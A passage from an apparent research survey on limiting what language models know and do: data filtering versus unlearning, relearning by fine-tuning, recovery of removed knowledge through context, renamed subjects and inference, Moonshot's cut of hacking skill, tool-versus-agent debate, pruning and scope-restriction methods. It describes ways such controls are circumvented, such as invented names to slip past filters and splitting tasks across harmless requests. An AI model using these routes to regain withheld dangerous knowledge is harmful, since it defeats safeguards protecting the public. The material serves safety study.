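The results on relearning are less one-sided. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU. It took three times as much after loss masking, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Filtering looked far better in *Deep Ignorance*, which compared it with other methods and used quiz scores instead of full recovery. Filtering's lead over RMU grew with model size,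 but larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, relative to their original training, whatever the method.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Filtering might make a model harder to control if the model can no longer recognize a dangerous subject. Two earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss found something like this with toxic text. Models that had seen less of it were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

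They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, which don't depend on rare facts. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model without medical knowledge could still learn to decline medical questions. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. A model whose training data had been filtered by token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. A model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

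The researchers suggest that the first model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used offensively. The drawback is that unfamiliar subjects are harder to tell apart. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to set different rules for the two.

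### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

Every filter makes mistakes, and a model that learns efficiently might pick up a good deal from a few mislabelled pages. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is highly sensitive to such errors. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. With enough pretraining, even a poor classifier can then work well. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could also learn to be more accurate than the weak labels they were trained on.

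Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a different approach to the same problem. The model trains on everything, but the developer reserves some of its weights for the unwanted subject and deletes them afterwards. In a simple version, let $m(x)$ be 1 if a text $x$ carries the "unwanted" label and 0 if it does not. Each training step then changes the weights that the developer will keep by

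$$\Delta\theta_{\text{keep}} = -\eta\,\big(1-m(x)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{keep}}} L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $L$ is the model's error on the text. For a labelled text the change is zero, so only the reserved weights can learn from it. Shilov and colleagues took up this approach in 2025 in their work on knowledge localization.

Both proposals are attractive because they might tolerate missing labels. Suppose the reserved weights have already learned a lot of virology when an unlabelled virology paper arrives. Those weights help predict the paper, so the error is smaller and the other weights have less to learn from it. Rathi and Radford describe this as the model learning to classify texts for itself from weak labels, and say the benefit should exist in principle. Labelling a harmless text as harmful is still a problem, because what the model learns from it goes into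 the reserved weights and is lost when they are removed.

Gradient routing also lacks the guarantee that perfect filtering provides. The model still trains on the unwanted text, and the weights that are kept develop alongside the ones that are deleted, so they may end up holding some of the unwanted knowledge. As with unlearning, a developer would have to fine-tune the model after the deletion to find out how much knowledge remained.

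### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In a much larger commercial example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone can now download the new model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so Moonshot cannot rely on filters around it.

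According to Moonshot's account, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company's model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

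*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws in real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the rival company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the improvement remained even after the removal of the material that seemed to teach it.

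The most likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Someone looking for a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input and test guesses, as programmers also do when fixing bugs. Almost every programming task gives a model practice in these skills, whereas a date may appear in only a few documents. The skills are clearly a form of ability, but they resemble the tendencies that O'Brien and colleagues consider hard to filter out.

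The comparison does not completely isolate general skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. A model that had never read about security might do much worse. But K3 presumably had the same knowledge and solved only a third of the tasks, so that knowledge alone cannot explain a score of 81%. The rise must come from later training on other subjects, along with any security material the filter missed.

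Moonshot's goal was also limited. The company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), and Moonshot says the best closed models remain ahead. A model can meet that standard and still be good at hacking. To reduce its hacking ability much further, Moonshot would probably have had to remove ordinary programming tasks as well, and programming is one of the model's main selling points. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

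## How missing knowledge comes back through context and inference

Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have gained much of its hacking skill from training on other subjects. A deployed model can also regain missing knowledge by reading it in its context or inferring it from what it still knows. Limits on a model's knowledge are therefore only as effective as the accompanying limits on its context. Filtering the context is not enough on its own either, because the model can still recite facts from its weights.

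### Ununlearning

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, gave the name "ununlearning" to the return of removed knowledge through in-context learning. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the same model after unlearning, and $x$ a question about the removed material. Ununlearning happens when some prompt $p$ makes the unlearned model answer as the original did:

$$\hat M(p + x) \approx M(x)$$

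The definition also covers knowledge that a model never had.

One example is a model that knows six basic features of animals: ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model must still understand "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then write that a "dax" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about daxes, which are tigers under another name.

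A better unlearning method would not help. At best, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen the word "tiger", and a model that had never seen it would understand the user's description just as well. Filtering the training data would not help either, for the same reason.

Shumailov and colleagues support this with reasoning rather than experiments, and how much comes back depends on the kind of knowledge. From "a big, striped cat", a model can infer that a tiger has whiskers and probably hunts, but not that wild tigers live in Asia, because nothing in the description implies it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, discuss a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts that applies here. A model has to be told an arbitrary fact, such as the year a novel appeared, because it follows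 from no rule, but it can work out a systematic fact, such as which of two decimals is larger, from rules that apply to new cases. If a developer removes an arbitrary fact, it returns only if someone supplies it, while a systematic fact can return from a description or without one.

### Who can supply the description

The argument depends on somebody being able to write the prompt. Someone who already has a dangerous method gains little from the model, but a person can often describe a result without knowing how to produce it. Suppose a developer has removed everything about soufflés. A user who once ate one can describe it as a light egg dish that rises in the oven and soon sinks. If the model retains information about how beaten egg whites behave when heated, it can generate a recipe that the user could not have written. One expert can also write a description for many other users to copy.

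The model must also be good enough at learning from what it reads. *CL-bench* showed that leading models often fail at this when every detail has to be right. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran a harmless test on models that lacked knowledge of a whole field. They trained models on English text from before 1931, the largest with 13 billion weights, and asked them to write programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Each model saw a few Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem.

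The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on web pages. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case the context contained a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale. The 13-billion-weight model knew about the United Nations, so some later text had slipped through the filter, and the test may slightly overstate what a model can learn this way. It may also understate it, because the models were small and a handful of examples helps much less than a textbook. Levine and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a missing field through the context is hard for weak models, but they do not show how much strong models could learn this way.

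Examples can also fail when unlearning has damaged the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model with 6 billion weights scored 78.9 on some material before unlearning by gradient ascent and zero afterwards. Five demonstrations in the prompt raised the score only to 0.01, while further training restored it to 78.2. The score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which an example cannot repair. The result is therefore poor evidence that a description would fail on a model that still worked.

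Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. Harmful requests can be hard to detect, because they may use an invented name for the subject, as with the dax, and because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Even a refusal may confirm to the user which line of enquiry is worth pursuing. A filter also has to recognize the subject that the developer removed, so the missing knowledge has to exist somewhere in the system, most safely in a separate classifier that never answers users.

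### When a model should use what it has forgotten

Users often have good reasons to put removed knowledge back into a prompt. If a developer has removed a novel from a model for copyright reasons, a reader who owns the book may want to paste in a chapter and get a summary. Someone may ask a company to erase their income from its model and later enter it to get help with a tax form. Many models that have undergone unlearning fail at such tasks.

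Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They asked about the removed authors with and without the correct answer in the context. On Gemma-2B-IT, which has 2 billion weights, the methods lowered scores by 15.5% to 100% when the answer was in the context. In one case, the context stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. A model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo, and one unlearned with RMU repeated a meaningless fragment.

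Peng and colleagues explain that most unlearning methods penalize a model for producing certain content, and that the penalty also affects cases where the same content appears in the prompt. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers rather than just penalizing the old ones, did less damage but also removed less of the targeted content.

Their repair, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the usual two. Training minimizes

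$$J(w) = -\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c C$$

where $L_f$ is the model's error on the forget set, which training now increases, and $L_r$ is its error on the retain set. The three $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The new term $C$ compares the current model, with weights $w$, to a frozen copy of the original. Both receive a question $q$ about removed material together with a text $c$ that answers it:

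$$C = \text{average of } \sum_a P_w(a\mid q,c)\,\log\frac{P_w(a\mid q,c)}{P_0(a\mid q,c)}$$

Here $P_w$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to an answer $a$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The model therefore learns to stop answering from memory while still answering from a supplied text as it did before.

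The table gives results after unlearning 5% of the authors. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. A low score without the text means successful forgetting, while a high score with the text means the model can still answer from what it reads. Each pair of figures lists ordinary unlearning first and the context-aware version second.

| Model | Method | Score without the text | Score with the text | General usefulness |
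|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

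The repair helped RMU most, taking it from almost complete failure to almost complete success. The drawbacks were small. NPO forgot slightly less on both models, and RMU lost two or three points of general usefulness. The repaired models did worse when Peng and colleagues put the answer in a long passage or mixed it with contradictory statements, but still much better than unrepaired models. The researchers tested no model with more than 8 billion weights.

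A developer wants this for private or copyrighted material, but for dangerous material it trains the model to be ununlearned. When $C$ reaches zero, the unlearned model answers from a supplied text exactly as the original would. The original presumably did at least as well with the text as without it, so the unlearned model now meets Shumailov and colleagues' definition of ununlearning, with the text $c$ as the prompt. Both papers therefore describe the same ability.

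Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless content. A developer could add the context term for private records and omit it for dangerous subjects, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether the model would treat the two differently. Relying on the damage that ordinary unlearning causes is also unsafe, because fine-tuning overcame a similar effect of circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

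### What the remaining facts imply

Even with nothing in the context, a model may be able to reconstruct a fact from others that it kept. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses family relations to show how. Suppose a model forgets that Anna is Ben's mother but still knows that Carl is Ben's father and that Anna, Carl's only wife, had all of his children. The missing fact follows. The paper calls this superficial unlearning. Unlearning is deep only if no set of logical rules $R$ can derive the target fact $k$ from the facts that remain:

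$$k \notin \text{everything that follows from } \mathcal{K}\setminus U \text{ under } R$$

Here $\mathcal K$ is the model's original knowledge and $U$ is the part removed. The developer wants $U$ to be as small as possible, because each removed premise may be a fact that somebody needs. But if five separate lines of reasoning lead to the target fact $k$, each has to lose at least one premise. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target to find which premises to remove. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether forgotten facts return through six kinds of logical step, such as ruling out one of two possibilities.

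Removing the premises from which a model could infer missing knowledge works best in a simple domain such as a family tree, where a developer can list them. The premises of a dangerous method may include much of school chemistry, and removing those would destroy the knowledge bordering the dangerous topic, which developers already struggle to keep.

Inference can also happen during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The training text never named the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. Three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, and the model was trained on about 5,000 slightly inaccurate ones for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city the code stood for, the model gave the right one, such as Paris, 56%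 of the time on average. It could also pick a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

The other tasks varied in difficulty. Models trained on single coin tosses gave some indication of whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 tosses to establish with 90% confidence. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the rule connecting them and invert it. They did poorly when each example came from one of two unnamed rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

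A filter that deleted every mention of Paris would have let all these distances through, so the mathematical guarantee behind perfect filtering would not have applied. The inference is also hard to observe, because the model never writes it down. When the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples into GPT-3.5's context instead of training it on them, it essentially failed to find the cities, so a test of in-context learning would not have revealed the danger. The model would probably have done better if they had let it reason in writing.

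Treutlein and colleagues considered the models of 2024 unlikely to do this in cases relevant to safety, because those cases would need much more complex inferences from much messier data. Later work extends the effect but does not settle that question. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned only to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then work out which one had produced a given set of replies. GPT-4o did not show this ability for every behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

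### Guessing what nobody has stated

Often the remaining facts only make some answers more likely than others. A fact that a developer has withheld is then like one that scientists have not yet discovered, in that it is true but the model has never seen it. Uzunoglu and colleagues studied how often models find such facts. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

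Their theory divides the statements a model has not seen into a frontier of plausible candidates and a far larger mass of arbitrary falsehoods. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\gamma$ is the average probability for the candidates the model actually proposes, then

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{false proposals on the frontier}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

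With $\gamma$ at one half, the model makes one false proposal for every discovery, and with $\gamma$ at 0.1 it makes nine. The total depends on the monofact rate $\hat\mu$, which is the number of statements that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents. For a well-calibrated model and a large set of data, the expected share of its statements that are discoveries lies roughly between

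$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,\hat\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If $\hat\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the share is between 1% and 10%. In the experiments, models trained on data with more monofacts did make more discoveries, in both fields and in two families of models.

The researchers were trying to encourage discovery, so applying their theory to withheld knowledge is an inference. A model might produce a missing fact among many wrong guesses, and whether that helps depends on how easily the user can tell which guess is right. Testing a guess about software may take a second, while testing one about a microbe may take months in a laboratory. The theory also suggests filtering whole subjects instead of isolated facts. If a developer removes one result but leaves the surrounding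 evidence, the result stays on the frontier. Removing that evidence too may place the result among the arbitrary falsehoods, though it would also reduce boundary knowledge, as such filtering usually does.

### Harmless skills in combination

Models can combine skills just as they combine facts. A model that can read a floor plan, follow a staff rota and compare locks has much of what it needs to plan a burglary, yet no developer would list any of these skills for removal. Developers also cannot review every combination, because even 100 skills form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, and many are what make a general model useful.

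Siddiqui and colleagues list this problem among the main obstacles to capability control. They think controls on the system around the model protect best against harmful combinations, because the combinations become visible only there. Such controls can still miss a task that a user spreads over several requests, each harmless on its own. For open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the training data. But data filtering works on identifiable subjects, and an open-weight model has no lasting outer control to catch harmful combinations it assembles from the remaining data.

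### Search and long reasoning

A user may not need to supply the description to an agent with web search, because the agent can look for the missing material itself. It can also reason at length, run programs and correct its mistakes.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such agents get in theoretical physics. Experts contributed 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Most extend a known result with known techniques. In one, the agent must adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and solve the equations numerically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web search and 46 without it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. In several cases where Astra's answer first looked wrong, the error was in the expert's solution.

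The small difference that search made has two explanations. First, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, including formulas that a human would have to look up. A filtered model would lack these formulas for the subject removed. Second, the agents probably derived most of the answers, which were not public as far as the researchers know, although some may have leaked when experts used AI tools on their own problems. If the same holds outside physics, withholding a particular result gives little protection while the model keeps the methods that lead to it, and withholding the methods should give more. This is an inference, because the test involved no filtered models and many facts in biology come from experiments that calculation cannot replace.

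Other evidence makes derivation look less reliable. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 43 problems that changed the conditions of a published theory and asked what would follow. The grading covered the parts of each solution as well as the final answer. Without outside help, the models completely solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. Tools improved the results of four of the five, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained. In mathematics, however, where a proof needs no laboratory, Chandra and colleagues note that agents have solved important open problems, including the million-dollar prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

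A model is less likely to derive a missing fact when more reasoning steps separate it from what the model knows, but this protection weakens as models reason better. If a derivation takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the derivation about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A filter that kept one model from deriving a fact may therefore fail for a later model trained on the same filtered data, because the later model reasons better.

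An operator can block web search or filter its results. This lowered Astra's score by only three problems out of 50, because the literature was already in its weights. A model trained on filtered data would lose more in the subject its developer removed, as intended, but its users would also lose current information on everything else. If the operator leaves search open, the agent can read what its developer left out of the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes this choice themselves and can connect it to any search engine or document collection.

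## Models built for one job

A narrow model, which has the skills for one job and little else, has fewer ways to recover missing knowledge. The debate over whether developers should prefer limited systems predates large language models, but researchers have only recently tested whether a language model can be narrow and still strong.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the dispute, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system use data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. A tool then explains the result to its user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

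Karnofsky's main example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it doesn't try to maximize anything in the world, and a driver who dislikes the route can ignore it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way or could be made to. Even Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with a score for each. A tool in his sense has no goal that would give it a reason to escape, so his proposal was different from locking a dangerous agent in a box.

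The proposal depends on the user's judgement. If a tool asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, anyone can pick the right one. But if it offers a plan with thousands of steps for curing a disease, the user may approve a harmful step without understanding it.

Karnofsky's definition of a tool limits what a system does, not what it knows, so a tool could know everything. The engineer Eric Drexler combined limits on action and knowledge in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that society could get the benefits of general intelligence from a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. No single system would need broad knowledge and long-term goals. These services could also speed up AI research without any one agent improving itself.

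Drexler didn't rule out that people would build agents, and he wrote that the importance of concerns about them was "assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, quotes that line and objects that anyone who can assemble safe systems from such parts can probably assemble dangerous agents from them too. If so, his model describes a safer way to build AI but doesn't give anyone a reason to keep to it.

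In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents have two advantages over tools. They are better at acting, because they need not wait for a person to approve each step. They are also better at thinking, because deciding which data to collect, which calculation to run next and when to stop are actions that a system can learn to choose well. For instance, a programming assistant that can run code will find faults that one limited to reading it will miss. A company that insists on tools would therefore lose to competitors that do not. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

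The commercial part of Gwern's forecast has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Most of an agent's knowledge still comes from pretraining, which involves no actions, so a tool can be very capable. But this does little to help Karnofsky's argument, because turning such a model into an agent takes only a program that carries out its suggestions and reports back the results.

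Gwern's argument is mainly about agency, though, and less about breadth. An agent can be narrow, like a self-driving car, which acts constantly but has no knowledge of chemistry. Even if agents outcompete non-agents, narrow agents might stay in use wherever they can do the job as well as general ones, so their future depends largely on how capable narrow models can be.

### Skills that need other skills first

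In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) began with the most obvious method, training a model from scratch only on data about its job. They tried it on an artificial task built from parity, which is 1 if a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each input had 64 such digits, plus four switches that told the network which task to do. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of four particular digits, and it had to discover for itself which four. With all four switches on, it had to give the parity of all 16 digits from the four simple tasks. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the answers to the simple tasks, the answer to this composite task is

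$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of the terms are 1.

Twenty-seven of the 40 networks trained on a mixture of all five tasks learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it.

This is less surprising given that there are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Being nearly right doesn't help either, because a parity guess based on 15 of the 16 digits is no better than chance. A network that already has the four simple answers only has to combine them. Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks did this, with one layer computing the simple answers and the next combining them. Networks with a single hidden layer were less able to do this, and only 19 of 40 learned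 the composite task, much more slowly.

A developer who removes everything outside the job from the training data may also remove the simpler skills a model needs to learn first. How often this happens with real jobs is unclear. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad body of text. The extra data that helped was also fairly narrow, covering only the four skills that the composite task requires. A developer who could list a job's prerequisites might be able to train on just those. The list is obvious for parity, but nobody has one for programming.

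### Cutting down a general model

If the broad training has to happen anyway, a developer could start with a general model and remove what the job does not need. Pruning does this by deleting neurons or other parts. For each part $g$, Michaud and colleagues measured how much the model's average error $L$ on the wanted task changed without it:

$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g)]\,\big|$$

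$\theta$ is the full set of weights, and $\theta_g$ is the same set with part $g$ removed. The pruning method deleted the parts with the lowest scores first. If every skill had its own neurons, this would leave a model that could do only its one job.

Pruning usually did not separate the skill the researchers wanted to keep from the one they wanted to remove. They trained small networks on two composite skills, each built from three simple ones, then pruned the networks to keep only one composite skill. The wanted skill deteriorated quickly, though 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. Even when they pruned as heavily as they could without losing the ability to restore the wanted skill, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The two skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random numbers each network started from, so pruning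 sometimes did separate them.

Some extra training before pruning helped a great deal. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill while adding a penalty called group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights into and out of one neuron. Because of the square root, the penalty pushes equally hard on neurons with small and large weights, so neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need shrink to zero. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the network tolerated much more pruning, and the researchers could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

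They then compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation. In one test, networks had to recognize handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. At a given size, pruning a general digit-reading network reached that accuracy with less data than either alternative, and only pruning reliably reached it with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers. The result was similar for language models that had to predict Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights, and then retraining it took far less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama.

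This comparison makes pruning look slightly better than it is, because the total excludes the data used to train the original Llama. Excluding that data is reasonable for a developer who already has a general model, but pruning does not reduce the broad training required.

Surprisingly, deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well, after moderate retraining, as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. Michaud and colleagues found no sign of separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. So pruning probably made the model smaller without very precise control over what it lost, though they did not test what their pruned models could still do outside Python.

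For safety, the most useful measurement would be whether a small specialist model has really lost its other abilities. In Lee and colleagues' work on distillation, a suppressed ability survived in a model that kept its old weights, so the most efficient way to make a specialist may be a poor way to remove its other abilities. Group lasso might fix this, but the evidence that it removes skills comes from the parity networks. On Llama, the researchers used it only to make pruning easier, and plain pruning with retraining seemed more efficient.

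Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence comes from a large collection of task-specific mechanisms or from one unified method that it applies to everything. Their experiments can't settle this. If it comes from many mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to extract the ones for a single job. If it comes from one method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

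### Training a general model to stay on task

Many companies would settle for a general model that declines everything outside its job. A shop's chatbot, for example, should not write code for customers. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to achieve this, with most tests run on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

The simplest method was an instruction at the start of the context to refuse anything off-topic, which every other method also included. Fine-tuning trained the model to answer relevant requests and reply "I cannot answer that" to others. Preference training taught it to prefer whichever of those two responses was right for the request. Circuit breaking scrambled its internal representation of irrelevant requests. The last method left the model unchanged and added a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity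 to determine whether to accept the request.

In the most demanding test, the researchers assigned Mistral-7B one of two jobs. One was six language tasks, such as summarizing and judging sentiment, and the other was mathematics and running simple programs. The tasks from each job served as examples of what to refuse for the other. The models also faced two kinds of request that were absent from training, quiz-style questions and everyday requests such as recipes. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the language job first and the figure for mathematics and programming second.

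| Method | Relevant requests wrongly refused | Irrelevant requests wrongly accepted, familiar kinds | Irrelevant requests wrongly accepted, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% / 16% | 30% / 67% | 58% / 72% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 72% / 48% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 46% / 22% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% / 16% | 0% / 0% | 21% / 4% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 46% / 36% |
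| Probe | 19% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 7% |

Every trained method does very well in the middle column. On new kinds of request, however, the fine-tuned language model accepted 72% of what it should have refused, which is worse than the instruction alone. It had learned to refuse mathematics and programming requests, but this did not generalize to recipes. In this case, more generalization would have improved the safety measure. Fine-tuning did much better in other tests when the researchers gave it a wider variety of requests to refuse. Greater variety may also explain why it did better on the mathematics job, where the examples to refuse covered six kinds of task instead of two.

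The best method depends on how common irrelevant requests are. Suppose a chatbot with the language job receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 are irrelevant and of new kinds. At the rates in the table, the probe would let through 18 of these but reject 1,862 legitimate requests, while fine-tuning would let through 144 and reject 98. A shop would choose fine-tuning, but a laboratory worried about a single bad answer might choose the probe. Fine-tuning also made the model better at its own job, with a quality score of 0.46 on the language tasks, compared with 0.25 for circuit breaking.

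Results varied widely between kinds of request, which the averages don't show. Circuit breaking was sensitive to small changes in its settings, but it held up better against prompts designed to defeat it. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's representation of only the last part of a prompt, while circuit breaking changed its representation of the whole prompt.

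All these methods only suppress abilities, so they offer little protection once someone has the weights. Limiting a model's tasks also doesn't necessarily limit its subjects, because a model restricted to summarizing can still summarize a paper on a dangerous subject, and a good summary explains the subject. Removing the unwanted knowledge first might make the refusals more reliable, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical models, but then the developer has to filter the training data.

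### Evo 2, a specialist with a gap

Biology is a good test of narrow models because it has strong ones and because some biological knowledge is dangerous. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a language model for DNA. It predicts which of DNA's four letters comes next, much as a chatbot predicts the next token, and it learned from about 9.3 trillion letters taken from all the main branches of life. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can write new stretches of DNA, but it cannot hold a conversation or look anything up.

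The model could still be dangerous despite being narrow, because its one subject includes the genomes of viruses. Its developers therefore excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data and kept viruses that infect bacteria. Genomes are easier to filter this way than web pages, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, while a web page can mention a virus in passing. The filtered data still contains some viral DNA, because animal genomes carry the remains of ancient viral infections.

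Evo 2's developers reported that, as they intended, the model was poor at predicting the excluded viral sequences and performed at about chance level when judging how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans. They also reported that it remained strong elsewhere. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model.

This roughly matches the pattern in *Deep Ignorance*. The boundary has a drawback here as well, because a model that has no information about these viruses can't help someone design a vaccine against one. Evo 2's weights are public, so its developers couldn't give vaccine researchers a fuller version and everyone else the restricted one.

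### General models at specialist work

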